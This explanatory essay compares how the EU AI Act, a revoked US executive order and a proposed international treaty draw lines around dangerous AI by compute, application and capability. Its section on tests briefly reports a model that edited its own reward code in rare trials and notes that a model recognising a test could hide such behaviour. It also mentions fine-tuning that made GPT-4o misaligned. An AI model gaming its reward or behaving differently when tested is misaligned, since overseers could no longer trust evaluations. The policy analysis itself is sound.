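The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, which show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test the European Commission added in July 2025, a model probably counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A large model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather doesn't count. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them and give information to companies that build on them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer can still sell it, but must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

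The same law draws lines by application, but for a different purpose. As adopted, it classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk because mistakes can hurt patients. A tumour classifier can therefore be classed as high-risk in Europe and still be safe from causing existential catastrophe.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold made sense because a biological model can be useful to an attacker at a size where a language model is barely usable for conversation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but proposals still use the higher threshold. Biometric Update describes a 2025 bill that would have the Department of Energy test systems above $10^{26}$ operations for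 dangers such as loss of control, and leave routine commercial AI alone.

### The research a treaty would restrict

A limit on computing power won't work for long if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They name four kinds:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
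- ways to train dangerous models on scattered computers or slip under the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would class each restricted project as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and make it available for review. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish Banned research. Work on medical diagnostics, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

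The version on the book's website restricts far more. It covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable or more efficient, even if only more efficient to use. Those methods include network designs and the procedures that adjust a network's weights, which tumour classifiers also use. A hospital team that found a better procedure could break this rule even if it had no interest in language models.

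The November version protects the hospital team, but it requires officials to predict what a discovery will lead to. The residual connection at first seemed to be a way to improve image recognition, but it later became part of the transformer. An official who asked whether it would work equally well for text might have flagged it, but might also have flagged many ideas that never proved useful.

The list of unrestricted research also shows that MIRI is mainly concerned about AI takeover. Encouraging research on drug-discovery software fits that concern, because such software is very unlikely to take over anything. But the program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was drug-discovery software. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive that kind of misuse, so they accept some of it in exchange for a narrower ban. They call restricting research "controversial and normally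 a bad idea", and they consider it necessary only because a limit on computing would otherwise become less effective over time.

### Where eight systems fall

ResNet-50 is a common image network and a smaller relative of the one for which Microsoft's researchers invented the residual connection. To classify one small picture, it does about four billion multiplications and as many additions, or $8 \times 10^9$ operations. Learning from a picture takes about three times as much, because the training program also has to work out how to change each weight. Training it for 100 passes over 1,000,000 images therefore takes

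$$3 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^6 \times 100 = 2.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Training ResNet-50 on its usual images takes about 4,000 times less compute than the treaty's lowest limit and four million times less than PauseAI's. A full-size mammogram can have over 100 times as many pixels as those images. Even with 120 times the compute, training would take about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, still more than 30 times below the treaty's lowest limit.

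For language models and other models that read sequences, a standard estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens the model reads in training. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and read 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Evo 1, the older of the two models behind the working virus genomes, had about seven billion weights and read roughly 300 billion letters, which gives about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. Suppose a small chemistry model has ten million weights and makes 100 passes over two million molecules, each written as about 50 characters. It needs only $6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, less than the image classifier.

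The table adds four more systems. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, puts AlphaGo Zero at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and GPT-4 at about $2 \times 10^{25}$. The figure for ESM3, a model that designs proteins, comes from its developers. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, comes from Epoch, as cited by Scher and colleagues. The last three columns show how each set of rules would treat a new model of the same kind and size.

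| System | Training FLOP | Proposed treaty | EU general-purpose rules | Revoked US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chemistry model (hypothetical) | $6 \times 10^{17}$ | Free | Outside | No report |
| Image classifier | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | Free | Outside | No report |
| Evo 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | Needs approval | Outside | No report |
| AlphaGo Zero | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | Needs approval | Outside | No report |
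| ESM3 | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned | Probably outside | Report |
| Evo 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned | Probably outside | Report |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Banned | Covered | No report |
| GPT-4 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | Banned | Covered, systemic risk | No report |

The amount of computing used to train these systems is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. AlphaGo Zero needed more than 20 times as much computing as Evo 1, although it can only play Go and Evo 1 helped write working virus genomes. AlphaGo Zero used most of that computing to play against itself, which the treaty explicitly counts as training, so it would need inspectors' approval. The chemistry model would not need any approval. The American order's lower limit for biology would have covered ESM3 and Evo 2 but was too high to cover Evo 1, and the order had no lower limit for chemistry models. Evo 2 would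 not meet the EU's rough test, which requires a model to generate language, images or video, because it generates DNA.

Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that their limits are meant to stop superintelligence. Among general language models trained with similar methods, more computing usually means more ability, and the treaty's limits rank DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 sensibly. Asking an inspector to approve a very large Go program is also a small burden. But being below the limit doesn't show that a system is safe.

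Lowering the limit far enough to cover the chemistry model wouldn't work either, because a gaming graphics card that performs $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second could train it in about eight hours. No inspector could find that run, so protection against such a model has to come mainly from controls on materials and laboratories.

### General models inside exempt products

An ordinary tumour classifier doesn't need the treaty's exception for medical technology, because the treaty already permits training below $10^{22}$ FLOP. A medical system above that threshold is much more likely to be a general model. The exception still has legitimate uses, because some narrow systems do need that much computing. AlphaGo Zero did, and a driving network that learns from years of video might. But a company could also ask to train a "medical assistant" with $10^{25}$ FLOP on patient records, textbooks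 and most of the internet. Although its application is medicine, it would probably also learn to write software. Officials could notice this from the training data, which the company would have to show them, but not from the product's name.

The company could also avoid asking by taking an existing general model with 70 billion weights and training it further on a billion tokens of radiology reports. By the same formula, this training would take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, well inside the free band. The treaty would allow the result, which is a general model sold as a medical product.

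Scher and colleagues accept this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed the creation of superintelligence by much. They warn that once models are that capable, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, which takes more invasive monitoring. Their judgement about existing models is harder to defend for the models of 2026, after METR's findings about research at Anthropic. If the treaty took effect today, the newest models would count as existing ones and stay in use.

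European law makes the company that trained the general model responsible for its general abilities, and the maker of the medical device responsible for the device. Under the Commission's guidelines, the device maker normally becomes responsible for the model as well only if its further training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This spares hospitals obligations they couldn't meet. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a model changes during further training, since 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects.

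### Falling training costs

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continues, an ability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today will take only $10^{22}$ after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}.$$

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need two years of continuous use to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP but only about a week to reach $10^{22}$. At the ordinary rate of algorithmic progress, a run that the treaty bans today could take about a week on hardware that nobody monitors in a little over four years. Sudden advances could make this happen earlier, since the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.

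The treaty responds to falling training costs in two ways. It restricts research, which is meant to slow the fall, and it lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs the council's approval. PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars, and suggests restricting the publication of training methods and perhaps limiting improvements to chips.

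Lowering the limits can eventually restrict harmless systems too. If officials cut the $10^{22}$ limit threefold every year, it would reach the full-size mammogram network in just over three years and the ordinary image classifier in under eight, unless training those systems also came to need less compute. After that, inspectors would need another way to separate cancer detectors from dangerous models. A compute limit without limits on research therefore exempts medical imaging only temporarily.

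Limits on training also don't cover computing done after training. Some recent models get better answers by computing for longer on each question, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could weaken their plan.

### Tests that miss capabilities

Scher and colleagues draw the line by computing, although they would prefer measured capability, which seems the most sensible line because capability is what people fear. They chose computing because developers know roughly how much a training run will take before they start, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues' ban on capable long-term planning agents would need a proxy for capability.

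Tests on the finished model can also miss what it can do. In 2022, Google researchers gave their language model PaLM a set of school maths problems. It solved about 18% when the worked examples in its instructions showed only the answers, and about 57% when they also showed the reasoning, with no change to its weights. Anyone who tested it only the first way would have badly underestimated it, and testers in 2026 can't know what better methods people will find next year.

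Rare behaviour is easy to miss as well. The model that Denison and colleagues trained edited its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. A tester who ran 500 trials would have had a

$$\left(1 - \frac{45}{32{,}768}\right)^{500} \approx 50\%$$

chance of never seeing it. A model that recognised the test could make the chance higher still. PauseAI wants tests before any deployment but says that relying on them fully is not enough.

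### Combining the lines

Each line has its own kind of mistake:

| Line | When officials can check it | What it may let through | What it may catch needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Before training | A general model sold for radiology | A harmless product in a field with strict rules |
| Generality | Partly before, from the data | A chemistry model that proposes poisons | A translator built on a general model |
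| Training compute | Before training | Small biological models and cheaper successors | A very large Go program |
| Measured capability | After training | A model whose testers missed something | A poker program that bluffs |

Most of the proposals combine at least two of these. Adding a condition with "or" covers more systems, both dangerous and harmless, while adding one with "and" covers fewer. PauseAI joins its three conditions with "or", so a model that meets any one of them is restricted. But it applies them only to general systems, which leaves out every narrow biological tool. The American order covered any model above a high limit, or above a lower limit for biology.

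To guard against takeover, it seems best to use a compute limit to decide which general models need close attention and then test those models, as in the 2025 bill. A limit of $10^{26}$ is probably too high, because none of the systems in the table would be tested. Biological and chemical models of any size need a separate rule based on what they can produce.

### Whether sector rules are enough

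Milton Mueller and other critics would rather not draw a general line. They can argue that harm comes from how people use a system, and that each field already has people who understand its harms. The American road-safety regulator, for example, didn't need a definition of superintelligence to deal with robotaxis that drove past school buses. Making a nerve agent is a crime whether or not the maker used AI. A compute limit, by contrast, would ban a model for its size before anybody had shown it could cause harm, and might delay life-saving medicines. Enforcing it could also give governments new powers to monitor researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but think unregulated superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom.

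LawAI, an institute that studies AI and law, replied to a similar argument in its comments on a draft report for California. It agrees that each policy should fit the problem at hand, but thinks at least some policies should treat foundation models as a separate category. In its view, the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, whoever makes or uses them, and their risks extend beyond any one field. A fault in one model's weights can affect every product built on that model.

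The critics' argument for sector rules works well for a mammogram classifier or a warehouse robot, where the worst outcome falls within one regulator's field. It is weak for a model that belongs to no field and so has no regulator, such as the unreleased model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. Laws against hacking applied, but they punish people after an attack, which doesn't help if the attack can't be undone. Someone who thinks AI can't cause irreversible harm on that scale can reasonably be satisfied with sector rules. The dispute about where to draw the line is largely about whether AI can cause such harm.
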